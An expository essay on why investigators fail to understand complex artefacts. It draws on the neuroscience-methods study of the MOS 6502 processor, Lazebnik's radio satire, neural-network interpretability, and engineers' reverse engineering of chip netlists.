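# Whether failures to understand complex artefacts lie in the methods or in the artefacts

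## The question, and what would count as understanding an artefact

Reverse engineering means finding out how a made thing works by examining it. Mechanics, locksmiths and chip analysts do it routinely, but investigators sometimes have a record of every wire and signal in a machine and still cannot say how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to an old video-game processor that engineers understand completely, and the methods did not explain it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, described a case with no textbook answer: the artificial neural network, a program that learns its task from examples. Anyone with a copy of an image-recognition network can read every number in it and repeat every step of its arithmetic, but neither Lillicrap and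 Kording nor anyone they knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

When investigators fail to understand a complex artefact, the fault may lie in their techniques, in the concepts they use to interpret their results, or in the artefact itself. The answer affects how research money should be spent. It makes sense to pay for better methods if they will produce understanding, but if no person could ever grasp the explanation, the effort should go elsewhere.

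### Three diagnoses

People who blame the methods hold that an explanation exists but present methods are not good enough to find it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. They acknowledge that explanations often cover only part of a mechanism and that methods scale badly to large networks. Most methods that trace a language model's computation explain one word or word fragment of output at a time. Even after finding a mechanism, a researcher may be unable to use it to control the behaviour. They call these problems "open challenges but not fundamental barriers" and cite active research in support. That research gives reason for hope, but its existence is not an argument that it will succeed.

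Others blame the mental model, meaning the concepts and expectations an investigator brings to a system, such as "this part stores a number". On this view, investigators misread good data. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, complained that biologists describe cells with vague words and arrows, whereas engineers have an exact, quantitative language. The inside of a radio would overwhelm an average biologist, but an engineer would understand it easily. Lazebnik concluded that a system's complexity partly reflects how little the observer understands it. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined researchers who measure a computer's voltages and heat, notice that the processor is busy during nearly every task, and declare it a hub. They can continue like this for years without asking what mechanism would produce the readings.

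The remaining diagnosis is that the system has no account short enough for a human to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, note that the numbers defining an advanced AI model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind runs to perhaps a paragraph, under a kilobyte. They argue that if anyone could compress the model that far, it probably need not have been so big. Shortening also leaves out the unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the dangers often are. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims only that a succinct or humanly comprehensible description may not exist.

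Size alone does not make an artefact hard to understand. A telephone directory is long, but a short rule explains how to use it. Attributing the failure to the artefact requires the stronger claim that the procedure itself, and not just the store of facts it draws on, is hard to describe briefly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the opposite belief the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they learn to handle new cases. They present it as a conjecture that must be true for mechanistic interpretability to succeed.

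### What should happen when tools or concepts improve

A failure today fits all three diagnoses about equally well. They differ over what comes next.

If poor techniques are the reason we fail to understand an artefact, better tools should produce explanations even if our concepts stay the same. Those explanations should come first for machines whose workings are already known, because a better method can be checked there. If our concepts are wrong, better tools will give more precise measurements of the wrong things. Lazebnik saw something like this in research on cell death, where biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year and a colleague's rule that more facts brought less understanding seemed to be true.

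Suppose someone introduces a better concept but no new instrument. If the mental model was at fault, old recordings should begin to make sense. Jonas and Kording gave the example of adders, circuits that add two numbers. An investigator who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them. If the system has no short accurate description, the new concept may clarify one part of it, but a more accurate description will still have to be longer, because each exception must be described separately. Any summary short enough to remember will be wrong for some unusual inputs.

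However, although one success shows that a system had an account people could grasp, repeated failures can't rule out that a better method will be found.

Few writers hold only one of these positions. Jonas and Kording asked for cleaner experiments, better theories and better data analysis. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) attributes the difficulty of understanding how networks learn to the complexity of the learning process, including its sensitivity to starting values, which seems to place the problem in the artefact. But it also suggests coarse-graining, or describing the system at a scale that ignores fine detail, as a promising route, and this would be a change of concepts.

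### Five tests of understanding

There are several ways to support a claim to understand a machine, and an old-fashioned room thermostat illustrates five of them. The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools enough, the strip touches an electrical contact and switches the boiler on. Many models also have a tiny heater next to the strip that runs whenever the boiler does.

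**Repair** was Lazebnik's test. If the thermostat's contact has corroded, someone who knows what it is for will clean it. But a repairer can also succeed without much understanding, by comparing the broken device with a working one and replacing whatever looks burnt. Lazebnik acknowledged this and pointed to a harder kind of fault, a tunable part that is out of adjustment but looks undamaged. The thermostat's heater is such a part. It warms the strip slightly ahead of the room, so that the boiler stops early and the heat left in the radiators brings the room up to the chosen temperature. If the heater gives too little heat, the room overshoots that temperature even though every component is intact. A repairer who doesn't realise that the thermostat has to anticipate the room's temperature will think that putting a heater inside a thermometer was a mistake.

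Jonas and Kording describe a standard by which we understand a brain region if we know its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them so exactly that an artificial component could replace it. If someone replaces the metal strip in a thermostat with an electronic sensor and a switch, and the boiler behaves as before, they knew what the strip does. They need not have known that the strip works by bending, since the sensor does not bend.

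**Predicting behaviour under new conditions.** If a lamp is placed directly below the thermostat, the heating will stay off while the room grows cold. Anyone who knows about the strip can foresee this. A statistician who had ten years of boiler records but didn't know about the strip could forecast ordinary winter days very well, but would not foresee this failure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish explanations that merely produce the same outputs as a network from those whose intermediate steps match the network's own, and they accept only the second kind. The difference matters because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two networks with identical outputs can compute them in radically different ways, and one may use a brittle shortcut.

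**Rebuilding the function.** Brown takes from the physicist Richard Feynman the idea that people who cannot recreate a thing may not have understood it. Building a working thermostat from a written description, in other materials, meets this condition, but copying one screw by screw does not. The condition has to be stricter for networks, because anyone can make a working network by running the learning procedure again without understanding it any better. Lillicrap and Kording therefore ask for an intermediate language in which a programmer could write the network's abilities directly as code, with no learning involved. In 2019 they had no such language for image recognition or the board game Go.

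**Describing the system at Marr's three levels.** The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing system needs three descriptions. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. For a thermostat, the problem is keeping a room near a chosen temperature without wasting fuel. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and how the system represents information. The thermostat represents temperature as the bend of its metal strip. It switches on below one threshold and off above a slightly higher one, so that the boiler doesn't flicker on and off. The implementation level describes the metals, the contact and the wires. An electronic thermostat can follow the same procedure with none of these parts, so a complete list of parts does not reveal the procedure.

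*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme to the systems behind chatbots. It distinguishes the function that shaped them, the solutions they seem to find, and how the network's units and connections implement those solutions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that people already know essentially everything, in a formal sense, about a network's implementation. The main gap is knowledge of the procedure it follows. People can therefore have all the data about a machine and still have no idea how it works.

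### Limits in practice and limits in principle

The claim that nobody can understand an artefact needs far more support than the claim that we do not understand it at present, because it covers every method that anyone might ever invent.

A limit on understanding is practical when the task is possible but takes more time, money or memory than anyone has. For example, a person could in theory check a large network's answer with pencil and paper, one multiplication at a time, but would die before finishing. A limit in principle holds whatever the resources. If someone tosses a coin a million times, almost certainly no analyst will find a description of the results much shorter than the full list, because there is no pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this kind of randomness as their model of the incomprehensible, and they argue that networks are different. A network that copes with cases it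 never met in training must have picked up some regularity, so there is structure to find. This seems right, and it rules out the most extreme pessimism, but it does not show that the structure is simple enough for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

Lillicrap and Kording consider three possible outcomes. Researchers may one day understand a network trained on a large collection of photographs, as they have managed other things that once looked impossible. Meaningful understanding of such a network may instead be impossible, in which case they suggest looking for a proof. It may also be impossible only for humans, and within reach of a more capable machine. The limit would then lie in human readers as much as in the network. This last possibility is less far-fetched than it was in 2019,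 because researchers now use language models to describe the parts of other networks.

### Why artefacts suit the question

When neuroscientists fail to explain a brain, it is always possible that they lacked the data. This is usually a weaker explanation for failing to understand an artefact, because investigators can record nearly all artefacts in full, alter any part, and run the same experiment again. Unlike biologists, investigators studying a neural network can make exact measurements and repeat experiments perfectly.

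Some artefacts also come with ground truth, a correct account of how they work that someone knows independently of the method being tested. Lazebnik learned from a high-school mathematics teacher to test an approach on a problem whose solution is known, which scientists call a positive control. A negative control applies the method where there is nothing to find, to see whether it produces a finding anyway. Hendrycks and Hiscott recount one for saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. The maps look persuasive, but they hardly changed when researchers overwrote layers of the network with random values.

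Designed machines are an easier test in one respect. Engineers build in modules partly so that other engineers can follow the work, while evolution and learning procedures don't produce modules for that reason. Jonas and Kording therefore warned against generalising from processors to brains. They also saw little reason to expect methods that fail on a simple processor to do better on a brain. This is reasonable but unproven, since a method can suit one kind of system and be useless on another.

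### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a long calculation made up of many small ones. Each small unit, called a neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a separate number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. A common rule is to pass on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Under this rule, a neuron with weights 3 and −4 that receives 2 and 1 computes 6 − 4 and passes on 2. If it receives 2 and 2, the total is −2 and it passes on zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer, such as "cat" or the next word of a sentence. The weights, of which large language models have billions, usually stay fixed while the network is in use, but the activations change with every input.

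Nobody chooses those weights by hand. Training starts from random values. A program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong the answers are, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, as Lillicrap and Kording note, and the result has millions of weights. Barez and colleagues write that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". To find out what a part contributes, researchers often ablate it. For example, they set a neuron's activation to zero, run the network again and compare the results. The same experiment on an animal or a chip is called a lesion. It can show that a task depends on the part, but not what the part does. Cutting the wire between a thermostat and its boiler stops the heating, even though the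 wire doesn't measure the temperature.

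## Neuroscience methods applied to a radio and a microprocessor

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik imagined handing a broken transistor radio to biologists who knew only that it was a box that should play music. The radio had about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell.

### The biologists' radio

The biologists first raise money for a large supply of identical working radios. They open them, sort the parts by shape, size and colour, and test whether changing the colours affects the sound. Then they remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios from close range and look for the damaged part in those that malfunction. One researcher happens to find a wire without which the music stops. The wire is the only link between the rest of the radio and a long extendable metal object, which biologists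 name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object that also seems essential and names it the Really Important Component. Some radios need the first object, while others that are apparently identical need the second. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which one a radio needs.

Readers who know old radios will probably guess that the two objects are aerials for different wavebands and that the switch selects the band. The biologists' findings are all correct, but they have been ranking parts by importance. Without the idea of an aerial or a waveband, they cannot describe what either part does.

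Lazebnik blamed biologists' vague language. An engineer's circuit diagram includes quantities such as capacitance, so another engineer can calculate what the circuit will do. Engineers can also spot a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in the diagram of a device they have never seen. Some biologists replied that they knew too little about cells to draw such diagrams. Lazebnik answered that without a formal description they could not tell what they needed to measure. Others felt that living things were different from machines, and Lazebnik compared them to people two centuries earlier who were shocked when a chemist made urea from non-living materials.

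Lazebnik's essay is satire and offers little evidence. Nobody gave the radio to a team of biologists, and Lazebnik assumed that an engineer could fix it. He had lost the radio's circuit diagram, and he admits in a caption that the radio was still broken.

In Brown's story about the computer, one researcher compares 25 normal computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, finds that activity in the controller and the processor is less closely linked in the broken ones, and can then diagnose other machines. A second pushes an electrode into the processor, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers, and declares it a number area. A third studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and learns that a proper picture requires the video card. The diagnoses are useful and the video card is necessary, but none of these researchers could build a computer. Brown complained that neuroscience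 had no shared theory of mechanisms to check such findings against.

### A chip with a known answer

Jonas and Kording carried out a version of Brown's story as an experiment on the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975. It ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and an almost identical chip ran Atari's video game console. It contains 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. Another team had already reconstructed the wiring from photographs of the chip and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

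Neuroscientists study animals while the animals do something, so Jonas and Kording needed behaviours for the chip. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and simulated ten seconds of each. The games ran without a player because the simulator was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware that handles the joystick. The "behaviour" was therefore a game starting up and drawing its pictures.

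They also described a satisfying account of the chip. The processor repeats a cycle in which it reads an instruction from memory and a decoder converts the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the arithmetic logic unit takes them from registers, which are small stores holding eight binary digits each, and adds them. The result goes into a register or back to memory, and the processor reads the next instruction. The account also covers smaller parts. The arithmetic logic unit contains an eight-digit adder, which is made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates. A gate is a few transistors that produce a 1 or a 0 according to a fixed rule. For example, a NAND gate produces a 0 only when both its inputs are 1.

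Most computer science students learn this account, and Donkey Kong doesn't appear at any level of it. The game is a list of instructions in memory, and the same transistors would run a spreadsheet with different instructions.

### Wiring and damage

The first analysis used only the wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording (2014), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, had described an algorithm that sorts nerve cells into types. It assumes that cells of one type have similar chances of connecting to cells of another type, and that these chances change with distance. For 950 cells from a mouse's retina, its groups agreed moderately well with the types anatomists recognise. Jonas and Kording then ran it on the part of the 6502 that contains three registers. One group contained the transistors that hold a digital state from one clock tick to the next. Two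 others mostly served as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled whether the registers took data from a shared set of wires or put data onto it.

In 2014 Jonas and Kording wrote that their method for grouping transistors "automatically discovers the structure of a microprocessor". In 2017 they presented the same result as "superficially impressive" and nowhere near an understanding of how the chip works. Both descriptions are fair. The groups match real differences in how the designers used the transistors, even though the chip has only one physical kind of transistor. But no one could learn from the groups what a register is for, or that the chip follows instructions. Without labels, the algorithm's output would have been a map of coloured dots, and the labels came from people who had the original schematics.

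Next they damaged the chip, one transistor at a time. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game got far enough to draw its first picture. The damage had no effect for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the chip has.)

Jonas and Kording called it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that transistors that mattered only to Donkey Kong were Donkey Kong transistors. Their reason was that the transistors perform simple operations such as addition and are not specialised for any game. Suppose that only Pitfall subtracts while starting up. Damaging a transistor that the chip uses only for subtraction would then stop Pitfall but not the other two games, and it would also stop any fourth game that subtracted early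 on. The result for the 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter may be just as misleading, since a transistor that a game does not need for its first picture could be essential a few seconds later.

### Recording the chip at work

Neuroscientists often measure what a nerve cell responds to, such as a line at a certain angle, and call this its tuning. Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, so Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on. They compared each transistor's spike rate during Space Invaders with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A small number of transistors showed strong tuning, and some seemed tuned to a particular brightness. They displayed five of these, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to brightness. They suspected that the tuning came from differences between stages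 of the game. If the screen is dark while a game loads and bright afterwards, any transistor that switches on more often in the second stage will seem tuned to brightness.

They also looked for transistors that switched on together. Among 64 transistors, most pairs showed very weak correlations or none, but the group as a whole was strongly coordinated. When they scrambled the recordings to simulate independent transistors, the number switching on at the same moment no longer matched the real chip. Experimenters have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group coordination in real neurons, and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. But the chip's transistors interact in a very simple way and still produce very similar statistics, so the pattern reveals little about the kind of interaction that produces it.

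Individual cells are hard to record in a living brain, so many studies measure the average activity of a region instead. The equivalent for the chip was the amount of switching in an area, smoothed over time. The resulting signals looked like brain recordings. Different areas had different rhythms, and the strength of the fluctuations fell as their frequency rose, roughly following a power law. Some neuroscientists take that relationship as a sign that a system is poised between order and disorder, but this is implausible for a games processor. The rhythms were real, but they were by-products of the computation. A program that repeats a short loop creates a rhythm at the loop's speed, whatever the loop computes.

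**Granger causality** is a way of guessing from recordings which parts of a system influence which others. To test whether region X influences region Y, an analyst predicts Y from its own past values, then predicts it again using the past values of X as well. If the second prediction is better, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. X can pass this test without causing Y, just as a falling barometer improves a forecast of rain without causing the rain. In the conditional version that Jonas and Kording used, both predictions also include the past values of the other recorded regions. This removes some errors of this kind, but not those due to something that wasn't recorded.

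Jonas and Kording applied the method to five regions: two parts of the decoder, the registers, the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero) and the accumulator, a register that holds the results of arithmetic. The analysis indicated that the decoder affects the status bits and the registers, and that the registers affect the accumulator. They confirmed that these influences exist. But the analysis also indicated communication between the two parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, although they work independently. During Pitfall it detected no influence of the accumulator on the registers, although there obviously is one. Someone who didn't already know the chip could not have told the correct results from the wrong ones.

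The last method, dimensionality reduction, approximately describes many recordings with a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording applied it to all 3,510 transistors at once, approximating each transistor's activity as a mixture of six shared signals in amounts that couldn't be negative. They chose six because that number gave the results that were easiest to interpret. They compared these signals with 25 whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, which keeps its parts in step, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it.

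This analysis was the most successful, since the clock and the read-write signal are real and important. However, a chip that only counted would also have a clock, so finding one does little to explain how this chip processes information. Jonas and Kording could recognise the signals only because they had a list of 25 to check against. Brain researchers have no such list, so they compare their results with whatever they happened to measure, such as an animal's position, and usually take a match to mean that the variable matters to how the brain works.

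### Were the methods at fault?

Students can learn how the 6502 works in a course, so this failure cannot be due to the machine being too complicated to explain. It is harder to tell how much the tools, the concepts and the design of the experiments each contributed.

The Granger causality analysis included a false arrow and omitted a real one, and a better tool might have got both right. The lesion experiment, by contrast, correctly identified which transistors a game needs in order to start. An investigator could still err by assuming that parts of the chip correspond to games, and a more precise lesion would not correct that assumption.

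Some readers attribute the failure entirely to missing concepts. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that the study lacked "a prior theory of which structures perform which computational roles", and that more data would not have helped. Pocket's *how brain scientists forgot that brains have owners* uses the study to illustrate Marr's remark that nobody can understand a bird's flight by studying only feathers. This explanation is mostly right about the lesion and tuning analyses, but a theory of what registers do would not have improved the Granger causality calculations. Jonas and Kording also had such a theory. They set it aside because brain researchers don't have one, and to test whether the standard analyses would lead them back to it.

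The experiment also had weaknesses. Jonas and Kording analysed a chip they already understood, and they judged that the results "stayed well short" of a satisfying understanding. They did not give the recordings to people who knew nothing about processor design, and they did not calculate an overall score for how much of the true diagram each method recovered. Their judgement is convincing because the gap is so wide, but a narrower gap would require a score.

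### Objections and replies

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some in the audience loved it and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* collected reactions in 2016. Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain's responses vary, whereas a processor does the same thing every time. When one circuit in a brain fails, others can often take over. Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Sejnowski also pointed out that a processor can run any program, but in the brain "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections themselves.

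Jonas and Kording accepted that brains and processors differ but argued that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor and no randomness, and an experimenter can record or alter anything in it. Redundancy makes lesions in a brain harder to interpret, because an important part may seem unnecessary when another takes over its function.

Sejnowski's point about software is harder to dismiss. No transistor could have been specific to Donkey Kong, because the game was not built into the chip. If learning changes a brain's connections, some of them could well be specific to a learned skill. It is therefore more reasonable to look for the parts responsible for one behaviour in a brain or a trained artificial network than in a processor. Jonas and Kording similarly allowed that studying tuning is arguably easier to justify in brains, because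 brain areas are more modular, but they warned that this modularity may be an illusion.

*Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster's article for Stanford's neuroscience institute, describes an experiment in which damaging a brain had less drastic effects than damaging the chip. Researchers recorded nearly all the neurons of a young zebrafish while it swam against an imaginary current, then destroyed small groups of them with a laser. The effects varied a great deal. When the fish lost one area thought to be important for swimming and posture, it swam more often. The fish only changed how it swam, whereas a processor tends either to run or to crash, so lesions in the fish may give an investigator more information. But Benster concludes that lesions across the whole circuit would still fail Jonas and Kording's test.

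Another objection is that starting a game involves many operations. The chip fetches instructions, compares numbers, copies data and draws pixels, and damage to any of these has the same result, a blank screen. Jonas and Kording agreed that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. They had not written special programs for the chip because biologists have no comparable way to make an animal's brain do just one thing. That choice keeps the comparison with neuroscience fair, but it weakens the case against lesions as a method, since they might work much better on the same chip with a simpler task.

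Jonas and Kording also did not use the most advanced analyses available. They described their tools as "classic" ones that graduate students learn, and said that newer methods might give some additional insight. Their claim was about "naïve use" of standard methods. Benster noted that they had also left out direct stimulation, in which an experimenter sets the state of a part and watches what follows. Someone who varied the voltages on one transistor would soon learn that it is a switch. They could then stimulate a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, then a small circuit such as an adder, and eventually every module on the chip. Combined with the wiring diagram, this might produce the account that engineers want.

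Benster did not report trying this, and the plan omits a difficult first step, which is finding out which transistors form a module. Even then, an adder for two eight-digit binary numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the table of results looks like addition only to someone who reads the voltages as binary numbers. Jonas and Kording wrote that their own idea of searching for an adder also required a strong understanding of binary encoding. Stimulation would be a better tool, but the investigator would still need the right concept.

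Michael Lewicki, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that one group's failure with a chip is weak evidence about a whole field that spends decades developing specialised tools and theories. Astronomers once had catalogues of planetary positions but did not know why the planets moved as they did, until Kepler found the laws of their motion and Newton explained them. Lewicki's objection is fair, because the study shows only that standard analyses did not produce the explanation unaided. People who used them for long enough might have found it. Lewicki agreed with Jonas and Kording that more data would not be enough.

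### Better methods on known systems

Later work has tested some of these excuses. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, asked whether lesions had failed because Jonas and Kording made them one at a time. They used simulated evolution to produce a network of only 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. It scores 337 on average, compared with about 1,650 for a person and 148 for random play.

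Silencing the network's neuron 0 did almost no harm, but cutting the loop that connects this neuron back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Neuron 0 stands for the choice to do nothing. An input pushes its activity up, and the loop holds it down. If only the loop is cut, the neuron overpowers the others and the player freezes. This doesn't happen if the neuron is silenced, or if the input is cut along with the loop. Brain researchers know of similar cases in cats and people, in which a second injury restores an ability that the first one took away.

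To deal with such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced neurons in combinations and calculated a Shapley value for each neuron. This measure comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. They disabled the neurons one after another in a random order and recorded how much the score changed as each was disabled. They then averaged each neuron's changes over 1,000 random orders, because even a small network has far too many orders to try them all. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most influential, though it had looked irrelevant when lesioned alone.

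So a better method corrected a serious error but did not explain the network. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that a Shapley value does not show what a neuron computes. They worked out why the player froze by examining the activity of the few parts the method had picked out and using the fact that neuron 0 meant "no action".

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the 6502 to test whether any method could outperform Granger causality. They altered transistors one at a time and noted which others changed within half a clock tick. This showed that true influences were rare, linking about 300 of 36,000 transistor pairs in one recording. They then trained a neural network to recognise such pairs in ordinary recordings of transistors from one half of the chip and tested it on transistors from the other half.

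The trained network averaged 0.48 for Donkey Kong on a measure where 1 would mean ranking every true link above every false one. Granger causality and simple correlation both averaged 0.13. The network did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders, which it was not trained on. The standard tools had therefore missed information that was in the recordings, which is good evidence that part of the original failure lay in the methods. But even a network with a perfect score would have produced only a list of which transistors affect which, and Jonas and Kording had started with a complete wiring diagram and found it insufficient.

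The list would also change over time. One transistor influenced many others at one moment in the recording and hardly any at another. Wang and Kording attribute this partly to the graphics chip, which interacts with the processor from outside.

### Known artefacts as positive controls

Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, a page about the project, that it arose because neuroscientists cannot tell whether their algorithms work without suitable data, and cannot tell whether the data are useful without algorithms that work. To avoid this problem, Jonas and Kording proposed that researchers try their methods on processors and other artefacts that people already understand before relying on them for brains. Such a test is a positive control, and it is easy to do because anyone can run the simulator for as long as they like and change anything in it.

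*Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) compares the chip study to a famous negative control in neuroscience from 2009, in which Bennett and coworkers applied a standard brain-scanning analysis to a dead salmon and found a response to stimulation. The chip study also produced false discoveries, such as the transistors that seemed tuned to brightness.

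Others have since built tests on the same principle. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the 6502 simulator among the datasets for testing methods that infer causes. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, researchers used the brain injuries of 581 stroke patients. They chose in advance which brain areas would produce a simulated disability, then checked how accurately four methods identified those areas. Using real injuries makes the test demanding, because strokes tend to damage certain areas together.

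A method that works on a known machine may still fail on an unknown one. Jonas and Kording warned against fitting methods too closely to the processor, and Wang and Kording's results illustrate the risk. Their network, trained on simulated brain scans, beat the older methods on most test sets but did badly on three whose behaviour was very different from anything in its training data.

Jonas and Kording also conceded that better testing might not be enough. If the brain is simple, a person can guess how it works, then test and improve the guess until it is right, but they wrote that otherwise this process "may not ever converge". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who praised the study in Science News, mentioned an old remark that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. He said he could not believe that we would never understand the brain.

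## How engineers recover a chip's function from its wiring

Jonas and Kording could run their experiments only because other people had already reverse-engineered the 6502. Engineers who work backwards from a chip's wiring know what circuits usually contain. If the neuroscience experiment failed because it lacked such concepts, these engineers should get much further with the same kind of machine.

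### From photographs to a working copy

The 6502's designers drew it by hand. Their paper plans are long gone, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, and there was no digital version. Programmers knew which instructions the chip could execute, but not which components executed them. Archaeology magazine's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* compares the chip to a type of pottery that survives in many examples but that nobody remembers how to make.

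Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman, who called their project Visual6502, dissolved the casing with sulphuric acid and photographed the chip under a microscope. NESdev Wiki's *Photos of MOS 6502D* reports that the team then stripped off the metal and the polysilicon, a form of silicon that serves as wiring, photographed the conducting regions underneath and aligned the two images. They traced the shapes in each layer by hand, using software they had written. For the 6502, this took about a month at the end of 2009, according to Visual6502.

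A program converted the shapes into a netlist, a complete list of a chip's components and the connections between them. It used only a few rules about which shapes touch. For example, on a chip like this, a strip of polysilicon that crosses a conducting region forms a transistor. In *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) report just eight errors among more than 20,000 components, and they corrected all eight while tracing. An earlier project on another old processor worked from tables of data and needed a long period of debugging.

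The team built the simulation by combining the netlist with a general-purpose transistor simulator. Up to this point, they needed to know only the chemistry of chips, the rules for overlapping shapes and the behaviour of a transistor. They did not need to know what a register is. They interpreted the circuit afterwards. NESdev Wiki's *MOS 6502* lists the photographs, the circuit and the simulator first, followed by separate studies of the chip's layout and of when data moves through it.

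### Finding an adder among unlabelled gates

One practical reason to automate the interpretation is that companies often have their chips made abroad, and a buyer may want to check that nobody has added a malicious circuit. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that takes a netlist of unlabelled logic gates and searches it for familiar modules. The method assumes that the analyst has a datasheet describing the chip's general purpose and its pins, but does not have the design itself.

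For example, a chip can add two binary numbers by using a one-bit adder for each column. Each adder receives a digit from each number and a carry from the previous column, and produces a digit of the answer and a new carry. The answer digit is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1 (three-input XOR). The new carry is 1 if at least two of the inputs are 1 (the majority function).

| Number of inputs that are 1 | Answer digit (XOR) | Carry (majority) |
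|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

To find these functions, the program takes each wire in the netlist and lists the sets of up to six other wires that completely determine its value. A typical gate has 15 to 35 such sets. For a set of three wires, the program has only eight combinations of inputs to work through. If the results match the majority function, the wire may be a carry. Designers can build a majority function from gates in several ways, but all of them give the same results, so the program does not need to recognise the arrangement. Where an XOR and a majority function share three inputs, the gates that compute them form a one-bit adder.

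Engineers next follow the carry wires. If the carry from one adder is an input to another, the two handle neighbouring columns. A chain of eight is an eight-bit adder, and the column where the chain starts holds the lowest digit. Suppose a chain of four receives 0110 and 0011, which are six and three. The first adder gets 0 and 1, so it produces 1 and no carry. The second gets 1 and 1 and produces 0 with a carry. The third gets 1, 0 and the carry, and also produces 0 with a carry. The last gets 0, 0 and the carry, and produces 1. The answer is 1001, or nine. Because the search checks one column at a time, it never has to try every possible pair of numbers.

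The program finds other modules by similar clues. A row of identical two-way switches that share a control wire is a multiplexer, which selects one of two numbers. In a counter, each digit flips only when all the lower digits are 1, so the cell that stores it must receive signals from the cells of all the lower digits. The program looks for this pattern of connections, then proves that the cells work as a counter.

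Some modules have no tidy chain, such as fast adders, which often calculate several carries at once. For these, Subramanyan and colleagues isolated the block of gates between two groups of wires and used an automatic prover to check whether some setting of the remaining inputs makes the block add, subtract or shift correctly for every pair of numbers. This identified the arithmetic logic unit in a version of the 8051, a common microcontroller, but they first had to look up the 8051's instructions to learn which operations to test.

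### How much the algorithms explain

An earlier version of the work, Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues' *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*, covers eight circuits with 39,136 gates in total. The program assigned 78% of the gates to modules in less than 16 minutes. One circuit was a version of the Intel 8080, a processor about as old as the 6502. The program assigned 59% of its 2,258 gates and found, among other things, seven adders or subtractors and 77 multiplexers. These papers don't cover the 6502 itself, but the 8080 is a close substitute, and a list of its adders and multiplexers is much nearer to the textbook account of a processor than anything the neuroscience methods produced.

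In the longer paper, coverage ranged from 45% to 93%. The program did best on large circuits with many repeated parts and worst on small ones with a lot of irregular control logic, the gates that determine what the chip does next. Missing control logic is a serious gap because someone who has found the adder and the registers still doesn't know what makes the chip add at one moment and fetch an instruction at another.

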